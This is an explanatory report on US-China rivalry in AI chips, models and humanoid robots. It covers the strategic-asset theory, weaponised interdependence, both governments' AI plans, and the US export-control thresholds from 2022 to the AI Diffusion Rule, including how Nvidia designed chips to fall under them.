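# US-China competition in AI chips, AI models and humanoid robots

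## What makes a technology a strategic asset

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and both governments regard AI and its hardware as a source of national power. They compete over AI chips, the processors used to build and run AI systems; AI models, the systems themselves; and, more recently, humanoid robots, general-purpose machines shaped roughly like people. The US government limits the chips that American firms may sell to China, and the Chinese government has limited exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers rely on. Both policies rest on the idea of a strategic asset, a good or technology that a state thinks it cannot leave to the market because the outcome of its rivalry with other states depends on it. Whether chips, models and robots are strategic assets depends on what each does, who can supply it and who gains from it.

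### What AI chips do and who makes them

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's request into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, which for a large model takes billions of multiplications per word. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor has relatively few powerful cores suited to varied tasks, while an AI chip devotes much of its area to simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors, which the American firm Nvidia and its rivals first built to draw video-game images, a job with the same repetitive structure. The arithmetic units sit idle if numbers reach them too slowly, so the best chips come with high-bandwidth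 memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data quickly.

Training sets a model's weights. A developer feeds the model examples, typically text in which it must predict the next word, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, the developer repeats this over trillions of words on thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, doesn't change the weights. A single answer takes little compute (processing power), but a service with hundreds of millions of users can need as much as training did. Training and inference now overlap, because developers also train models by having them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so much of training consists of running the model.

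The difference between chips and models matters to governments in practice because chips are physical goods shipped across borders, while a trained model is a file that can be copied. Anyone who obtains a copy needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The table shows the main stages of making one. The ranking of countries comes from Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous market analysis whose rankings are safer to trust than its exact percentages.

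| Stage | What happens | Leading country |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom) |
| Lithography machines | Toolmakers build the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | Netherlands (ASML, the only supplier) |
| Materials | Chemical firms supply silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Japan |
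| Fabrication | A factory, or foundry, builds the circuits on a wafer layer by layer | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| HBM | Memory makers stack chips and wire them together vertically | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) |
| Packaging | A specialist plant mounts processor and HBM side by side on a densely wired base | Taiwan (TSMC, ASE) |

The semiconductor industry as a whole shows the same division of labour. According to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025), the United States accounts for 51% of chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuit designs, but only 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. American firms also have 47% of the market for manufacturing equipment, against 26% for Japan and 18% for the European Union. Yet no American firm sells an EUV machine. A country's market share is therefore a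 poor guide to its power to stop production, which depends on whether buyers have other suppliers. Market shares also change, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, expects China to overtake Taiwan in chip design in 2026.

### The Ding-Dafoe test

Governments have seldom explained what earns a technology the word "strategic". Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a test. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then both at the University of Oxford, express it as a product of three factors:

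strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on the nation at large, so the firm or military service making the decision does not fully take it into account. Nationalization is the degree of rivalry, or how far the external effect favours one nation over its competitors. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

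The factors multiply, so an asset that scores zero on one of them is not strategic, however high it scores on the others. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy such weapons, so no leader needs to worry about the supply. A brewing technique that rewards whoever masters it first creates an external effect, but the industry is too small to shift the balance of power. ITER, the 35-nation project to demonstrate nuclear fusion, is important and nearly impossible for a competitor to match, but its benefits will spread across countries.

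Ding and Dafoe distinguish the external effects by how they arise. Cumulative effects occur where experience, scale or an early start keeps latecomers out. Their standard case is aircraft engines, where research costs are so high and the learning curve so steep that China's defence firms still lagged behind the leading producers when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite state support. Private investors tend to spend less on such industries than would be best for the nation, because the returns are slow and risky.

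Infrastructure effects are benefits that spill over from one user to many others. Radar before the Second World War shows how an organisation can waste them. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and had a technical lead at first, but it shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but nobody sent up fighters. Britain's radar sets were somewhat inferior, but it built them into a single air defence system.

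Dependency effects arise when a country relies on a supplier that an adversary could cut off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and the British naval blockade stopped the shipments. Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not developed synthetic nitrogen. A cut-off does the most harm when a country has no substitute, but it also gives that country a strong reason to develop one.

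The effects can conflict. When Winston Churchill considered switching the British navy from coal to oil, oil was expected to make ships faster and extend their range, which would benefit the whole military. But Britain had plenty of coal in its own mines and would have to import oil from distant countries, so it could gain the infrastructure benefit only by accepting a dependency on them.

American policy in the 1980s shows how easily officials can misjudge which assets are strategic. In 1986 Washington designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many machine tools were standard products made in several countries, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan. The real exposure was in narrow niches such as grinders for ceramics.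 Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked Avtex, an American clothing company that was the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets. When Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, officials had to arrange a rescue. These episodes show the danger of labelling a whole sector strategic without checking which parts of it lack substitutes, but Ding and Dafoe do not claim that they prove their theory, since too many other things affect a country's wealth and power.

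### Chips, models and robots under the test

Chips easily qualify as a strategic asset. Only a few firms have the capital and experience to stay at the leading edge, advances in chips improve products from computers to machine tools, and military and civilian buyers depend on a handful of foundries. Chips have also grown in economic importance. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that AI data-centre chips will make up as much as roughly half of the industry's revenue in 2026. The claim that advances in chips benefit other industries is the weakest part of the case. Ding and Dafoe cite research in which chip firms captured most of the benefit of their own research and development, which would leave less of a market failure for the state to correct. The arguments about barriers to entry and dependence on a few foundries do not rely on that claim.

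AI models are harder to classify. Ding and Dafoe treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and think infrastructure effects matter most for it. If AI follows the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, its gains will arrive over decades, as firms and armies reorganise around it. A country that uses AI widely could then gain more than the country that builds the best model first. Ding and Dafoe wrote before the current generation of chatbots. Training a frontier model now costs so much that few companies can afford it, which has strengthened the cumulative effect.

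The test leaves rivalry unclear for AI models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its benefits cross borders within hours of release. A model that its developer keeps behind a paid service is easier to reserve for friendly customers, though rivals may still learn from its outputs. Two equally capable models can therefore differ in strategic level only because their developers released them differently. Much also depends on how quickly a competitor catches up, but the formula has no threshold for when a lead is long enough to matter, whether three months or three years.

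For humanoid robots, the doubtful factor is importance. A machine that could take over much of the manual work in factories, warehouses or army depots would plainly qualify, but a state that acts on that prospect today is betting on a forecast. As with machine tools, it is also unclear whether the label should go to the whole robot or to parts such as the actuators (the motor, gearing and sensors that move a joint). A country might buy finished robots from several suppliers that all use parts from one place. Ding and Dafoe admit that their framework does not settle how broadly to draw the category. They also describe a danger they call the "poisoned-chalice logic", in which an adversary that supplies a component could tamper with it. That worry applies with some force to a robot with cameras and a network connection.

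Even if a technology is clearly a strategic asset, that does not justify any particular policy. Officials can back the wrong firms or reward lobbyists, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that such failures may do more harm than the market failure the state meant to correct.

### Interdependence as a weapon

A state gains power over others when it controls a supply they depend on and cannot replace. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states come to have such control without planning it. Businesses that trade across borders tend to converge on a few intermediaries, or hubs, because a service becomes more useful as more people join it and large providers have lower costs. The companies that built the hubs wanted efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can also use it to watch what passes through or to shut others out. The paper calls these uses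 the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a competing system from what is now Citibank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012 the European Union, under pressure from Washington and worried itself about Iran's nuclear programme, barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran's major banks, including the central bank, lost their connection to the international payment system, and restoring it became one of Iran's chief aims in the nuclear negotiations that followed.

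The case also shows the limits of a chokepoint. SWIFT is in Europe, so the United States might have struggled to act if Europe had firmly opposed it. When Washington left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and pressed for a new cut-off, SWIFT complied, and European politicians began to discuss a payment channel of their own. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, theorists of interdependence, held that dependence runs both ways and expected lopsided networks to even out in this way, as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that once everyone uses a hub, anyone who leaves on their own is worse off, so the imbalance can last for a long time.

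Chip production only partly resembles SWIFT. Farrell and Newman studied financial messaging and the internet, and offered only anecdotal evidence about supply chains. A company doesn't gain from buying from TSMC merely because others do, but scale and accumulated experience still concentrate production in hubs, which lie in several jurisdictions. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia but not over ASML or TSMC, so it must persuade the Dutch and Taiwanese governments or apply its own law abroad. China has hubs too, and Farrell and Newman already counted it among the few powers increasingly able to use such hubs.

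### Export controls and the Entity List

The usual legal tool for closing a chokepoint in goods is an export control, which requires a government licence to send a good, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for most commercial technology. An item can need a licence because it is on the Commerce Control List, or because of its destination, its buyer or its intended use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule based on intended use. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than a set amount of processing power to companies headquartered in China.

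American export controls continue to cover a good after it leaves the United States, whether its foreign owner ships it to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country. They also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS needs this reach because of diversion, the movement of a controlled good to an unauthorised buyer or country.

The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, traces the list to February 1997, when the concern was that goods would be diverted to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The current regulation is much broader and lets BIS list anyone it reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign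 policy interests. A company can therefore be listed without having broken any export rule. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides on additions and removals.

Each listing specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications; the most common policy is a presumption of denial. American firms may still do other business with a listed company, though BIS advises caution.

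The restrictions do not cover a legally separate subsidiary merely because its parent is on the list, unless the subsidiary acts as a front. BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), the rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, so stakes of 30% and 20% would be enough. BIS suspended the rule that November and has extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Washington agreed to hold the rule back as part of a trade truce, in return for Beijing's suspension of its restrictions on rare earth minerals. Each government temporarily gave up using a chokepoint against the other.

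Controls also harm the country that imposes them. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. A ban on sales to China would exploit that position, but it would also send Chinese orders to European and Japanese competitors, which could spend the income on better machines. Unless allies join the ban, the US has to weigh the dependency effect it would exploit against the cumulative effect that would help its competitors.

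### The security dilemma

A state subject to a control has to guess at its purpose. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* restates the political scientist Robert Jervis's classic account of what can follow. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other state responds, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and the two can spiral into hostility even though both wanted only security. The dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence and when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

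Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The same chips can train a model that finds software weaknesses in order to repair them and one that finds them in order to break in. An American official may see a chip control as protection against a better-armed Chinese military, while a Chinese official may see it as an attempt to hold down China's whole economy. Either could be right. The security dilemma applies only where both states would be content with security. If one of them wants domination, reassuring it is a mistake. Jervis also thought cooperation more likely when a state that keeps its word loses little if the other cheats. That condition is hard to meet when both sides believe an early lead in a technology may be decisive.

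### The cases

The history of how the two governments came to define the contest comes before the cases, because it partly shows whether they see each other as rivals for security or for dominance. American chip controls are the first case, because chips meet every part of the test and Washington has used its chokepoint there most openly. Smugglers and foreign data centres offer ways around the controls, and the main attempt at a substitute is the AI chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. The positions are reversed for rare earths and other minerals, where China is the supplier. For AI models, the main question is rivalry, since open weights and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) both affect how long a lead can last. Governments are already treating humanoid robots as strategic, although the technology's importance is still in doubt. The talks between Washington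 and Beijing about AI risk come last, because a security dilemma would do the most harm there.

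## How Washington and Beijing came to define the contest

The Chinese government described AI as an object of international rivalry in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, and American officials soon adopted similar language. But the two governments define winning differently. In their plans and speeches, it can mean building the most capable models, using AI throughout the economy, doing without foreign suppliers, or selling to the rest of the world, and a country can achieve one of these goals while failing at another.

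### China's plans

Beijing's first concern was its dependence on foreign parts. Chinese factories assembled much of the world's electronics but bought many of the most valuable components abroad. In May 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan for ten sectors, including information technology and robotics. The council wanted Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Foreign companies objected that China could reach these targets only by pushing them out of its market, and in 2018 the Trump administration aimed its tariffs partly at the sectors in the plan. The Chinese premier's annual report stopped mentioning the plan in 2019, but the government kept the goal of replacing foreign components.

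In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan devoted to AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Over the same period the core AI industry would grow from 150 billion yuan to more than 1 trillion. The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It wanted a "first-mover advantage" and also planned to use AI in medicine, farming, city management and national defence.

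By 2025 China's AI policy put adoption first. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as "AI Plus", asks officials to spread AI through six areas, including science, industry and public administration. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It wants China to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The smart devices include phones, cars, watches and robots, so China could come close to the penetration targets largely by replacing its phones, without its companies becoming more productive. The initiative also supports AI chips and open-source software, and encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work.

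The National People's Congress adopted the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies where China is weak. They want better advanced chip manufacturing, high-performance processors and denser memory, and they will study whether to build extremely large computing clusters. They list embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot, as an industry of the future alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and they want to bring humanoid robots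 to market faster.

American export controls explain part of the change. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out in the DigiChina forum that Beijing wrote the previous plan before Washington restricted advanced chips in 2022. He finds the new one more concerned with security and with breaking bottlenecks. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers also noticed an air of confidence in the plan. In it, the researcher Meicen Sun says that five years ago Chinese science policymakers still thought of themselves as catching up. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese armed forces' term for fighting with AI and autonomous systems.

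### American aims

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did much to make Washington see AI as a contest with China. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete in the age of AI and that China could overtake it as the world leader in the field within a decade. It urged Washington to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

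Eighteen months later the Biden administration rejected that kind of limit. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips". The old approach allowed China to advance freely as long as America advanced too. The new goal has no upper limit, and the United States can pursue it by moving faster or by slowing China down.

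Sullivan pointed to $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, and he said export controls could be a "new strategic asset" that would harm adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. His example was Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, but Chinese officials had little reason to assume that Washington would use the controls only against Russia. Three weeks after Sullivan's remarks, the administration announced its first sweeping controls on chips for China. He later summed up the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict.

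The second Trump administration made the race explicit in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan compares this race to the space race, but the analogy is imperfect because neither government has named a goal for AI that would be as easy to recognise as a Moon landing.

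According to its summary of the plan, the White House wants America to have the most powerful AI systems, to lead in applying them, and to persuade the rest of the world to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. These goals can conflict. Withholding chips from China may protect America's lead in frontier models, but selling them could increase American market share and keep Chinese developers building on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues for selling. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that publishes on AI risk, notes that this argument also suits his business.

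In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House said that he and President Trump had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement still referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, including systems that already exist. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for one that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. The term's appearance in an official document therefore isn't evidence that either government has built superintelligence or is trying to.

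### What each side counts as winning

The table compares the two governments' aims under each meaning of winning.

| Meaning of winning | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Have the world's most powerful AI systems | Reach a world-leading level by 2030; explore routes to general AI |
| Adoption at home | Lead the world in applying AI, mainly by removing regulatory barriers | Spread smart devices and agents to a rate above 90% by 2030 |
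| Self-reliance | Bring more chip manufacturing back to the United States | Develop Chinese chips, software and equipment that foreign governments can't cut off |
| World market share | Export American chips, models and standards to allies and partners | Promote Chinese open-source technology and AI cooperation, especially with developing countries |

Chorzempa argues in the DigiChina forum that the American and Chinese governments' AI plans have striking similarities. Both present AI as crucial to strategic competition, seek faster development and wider use, and favour open-source AI despite its risks. It is therefore only partly true that America is racing towards AGI with closed models while China spreads open ones, as writers often say. Chorzempa sees the greatest difference in the role of the state. Washington wants to remove barriers for private companies, while Beijing organises computing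 networks and data markets, and supports domestic suppliers to reduce China's dependence on American ones.

The meanings differ in how much one country's success harms the other. Only one country can have the best model at a given moment, and a buyer who chooses a Chinese system may not buy an American one. If the contest is over adoption, the United States loses nothing when a Chinese hospital uses AI well, unless the resulting wealth pays for weapons. Self-reliance lies in between. When China makes its own chips, foreign suppliers lose orders and their governments lose the power to cut China off. In the EUCLERA translation, China's planners also promise to strengthen the country's advantages in rare earths, on which other countries depend.

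### Ding's diffusion argument

Whether adoption or the frontier matters more for national power is an old question. Jeffrey Ding, who developed the test for strategic assets with Dafoe, argues that adoption matters more in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Many historians and strategists assume that a country rises by dominating the new industries of its day and keeping the profits. Ding thinks this overlooks how slowly general-purpose technologies spread, a pattern he and Dafoe described. Firms have to redesign their factories, train staff and develop complementary tools before they gain much, so the advantage goes to the country with the broadest supply of competent engineers, even if other countries have more star inventors.

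In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing, and the many mechanical engineers who could put them to use. Japan is a later example. In the 1980s its companies took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by a much larger supply of people trained in computing, and Japan never caught up.

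Ding has also argued that observers overestimate China's technological power because they look at its inventions rather than at how well it spreads them. Some of the comments in DigiChina's forum on the new five-year plan support him. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, cites an estimate by a Chinese state-backed think tank that about 28% of computing in China uses the cloud, against roughly 60% in the United States. Smaller organisations often reach AI through cloud services, so the gap could slow adoption. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that more of China's research breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes, which are poorly connected to the companies that could use them. If Ding is right, AI Plus addresses one of China's main weaknesses, and an American government focused on keeping its lead at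 the frontier could neglect the spread of technology, which is one of its country's strengths.

The argument rests on a few historical cases, in which education, natural resources and war also affected which country rose. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, since a company can start using a model over the internet without rebuilding its factory. But getting much value from it may still require the slow reorganisation that Ding describes.

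### The case for a decisive lead

The main objection is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could speed up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, he argued, a developer could run millions of copies and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. The resulting systems could design new weapons and find ways around an opponent's defences. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could give a country as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

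A short lead might matter if automated research sped up AI progress. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. That gap is modest at the current pace, but if automated research made progress ten times faster, the leader could make more than five years of ordinary progress in that time. David Sacks, until recently the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, made the political version of the argument when he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

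Several obstacles could keep a lead from becoming decisive. Automated AI researchers would still need chips and time to run experiments, so ten times as many of them may not produce ten times the progress. The rival could steal the model or learn from its outputs before the gap grew. The leader would also have to build and test any new weapon and train its military to use it, which is the kind of slow adoption that Ding emphasises. Even then, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might act before the leader was ready.

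None of the technologies in Ding's history could do their own research, so the history cannot rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario. But no one has yet shown that automated research would accelerate as much as the scenario requires. If it does not, a lead of a few months at the frontier is worth much less than Sacks suggested, and adoption probably matters more.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

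American officials and advisers have often assumed that China's leaders share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too.

China's published plans give only limited support to that claim. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report didn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan merely encourages researchers to explore paths towards it. She thinks officials regard AGI as worth pursuing but don't want companies to stake everything on it. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, the AI Plus directive also stops short of pursuing AGI, although its emphasis on basic capabilities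 suggests ambitions beyond immediate applications. Rebecca Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that planners are betting heavily on robots and other AI systems, and she sees self-reliance, diffusion and "a lot of hype" in that bet.

The plan's wording is also open to dispute. Costigan translates one Chinese term in it as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a mind like a human's. Triolo, in the same forum, translates it as "artificial general intelligence", and Chinese writers commonly use the term in that sense. The Politburo, a top decision-making body of the Communist Party, used it in April 2023 when it told officials to take the development of general AI seriously. The five-year plan also includes a project to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", though the plan lists it under brain research and sets no deadline.

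Some analysts think Americans have misjudged what kind of race they are in. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET, argues that Chinese institutions are pursuing AGI by routes other than ever larger language models. One is to place AI in factories, streets and public services, where it can learn from the physical world. On that view, spreading AI through the economy is also a way to reach AGI, so China's emphasis on adoption is weaker evidence of its ultimate aims than Costigan's reading suggests.

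Beijing seems to want world-leading AI and to be keeping the route to AGI open, rather than rushing to build superintelligence first. It encourages companies to publish their models, which would be an odd choice if it believed that a few months' exclusive lead would decide the contest. Some Chinese companies are more single-minded about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI developer DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create it.

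But public plans can't rule out a secret programme, and Beijing's restraint may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Schaefer thinks American controls are pushing China to use its existing hardware more efficiently. A government short of chips has good reason to emphasise applications, whatever it believes about superintelligence. Its priorities could change if advanced chips became plentiful.

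## US chip export controls, from the 2022 thresholds to the H200 sales

China's shortage of AI chips is partly a result of American law. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has refused applications by default. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just outside the controls. BIS tightened its rules in 2023, and the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, in April 2025. Nine months later it opened the way for sales of the H200, which is several times as powerful. By late November 2026 few H200s had reached China, largely because Beijing had withheld its own approval.

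### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first sweeping controls on October 7, 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced AI chips, some of the equipment for making them, and computers containing them. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or make high-end chips for military use. A weapons laboratory and a shopping website can use the same chip, so BIS applied the rule to every buyer in China.

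A chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was for the speed at which the chip could exchange data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this threshold as 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

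The second test was there because developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a fast processor sits idle if its links are slow. But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by making chips that missed one. It slowed the links on its A100 and H100 processors to 400 gigabytes a second, kept their speed at AI arithmetic the same, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with careful programming to make up for the slower links.

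### The 2023 formulas

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, around which, as CSET notes, Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips. BIS kept the threshold for processing power and added a measure of how densely a chip packs that power. Squire Patton Boggs (2023), another law firm, explains that BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The two measures are:

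total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor silicon in square millimetres

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. BIS uses whichever operation gives the highest score and ignores the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros.

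The fastest version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.4. If Nvidia had cut the design into four equal chips, each would have had a TPP of only 3,958 but the same density of 19.4, so the new rule would still have covered them.

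Nvidia then designed the H20, keeping the silicon the same size but cutting the processing speed to about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9. The table compares both chips with the thresholds that Export Compliance Daily lists. A chip falls under the rule if it meets the criteria in any one row.

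| TPP | Performance density | H100 (15,832; 19.4) | H20 (2,368; 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Controlled | TPP too low |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Controlled | Density too low |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Above this range | TPP too low by 32 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Above this range | Density too low |

The H20 was therefore about 1% below one threshold and 9% below another. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at up to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, which matches the ratio of the chips' TPP scores.

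Neither formula accounts for memory. A chip must read the model's weights from memory to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. The H20's memory transfers about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training frontier models but a good chip for running them. The omission of memory from the rule became more important as developers used more inference, including during training.

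BIS applied the lower thresholds only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. The 4,800 threshold also applied to gaming chips, so the revision covered some of Nvidia's fastest graphics cards. The revision also extended the licence requirement to countries in the Middle East and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chipmaking equipment from the start, because a ban on finished chips does little if the buyer can make its own. The 2022 rule covered tools and parts bound for Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory, and Americans needed a licence to help those factories. BIS revised these controls a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

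The US also needed help from its allies. The Dutch government had already withheld permission for ASML to sell EUV machines to China. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some less advanced equipment.

In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM exports based on a memory stack's bandwidth per square millimetre, setting the limit low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. The rule also applied to South Korean manufacturers because their factories use American technology. It did not apply to HBM already mounted beside a processor, so Chinese companies could still buy HBM as part of an H20 but could no longer freely buy it for their own chips.

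The Trump administration has defended the equipment controls while allowing more chip sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the controls were crucial to keeping America's technological lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Selling chips while withholding the machines for making substitutes makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

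### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) justified the rule by arguing that frontier models could help people design and use weapons of mass destruction, and could make military decisions faster and more accurate. Officials also worried that Chinese developers would end up using chips sold to other countries.

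The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries received an allocation. The standard allocation was about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

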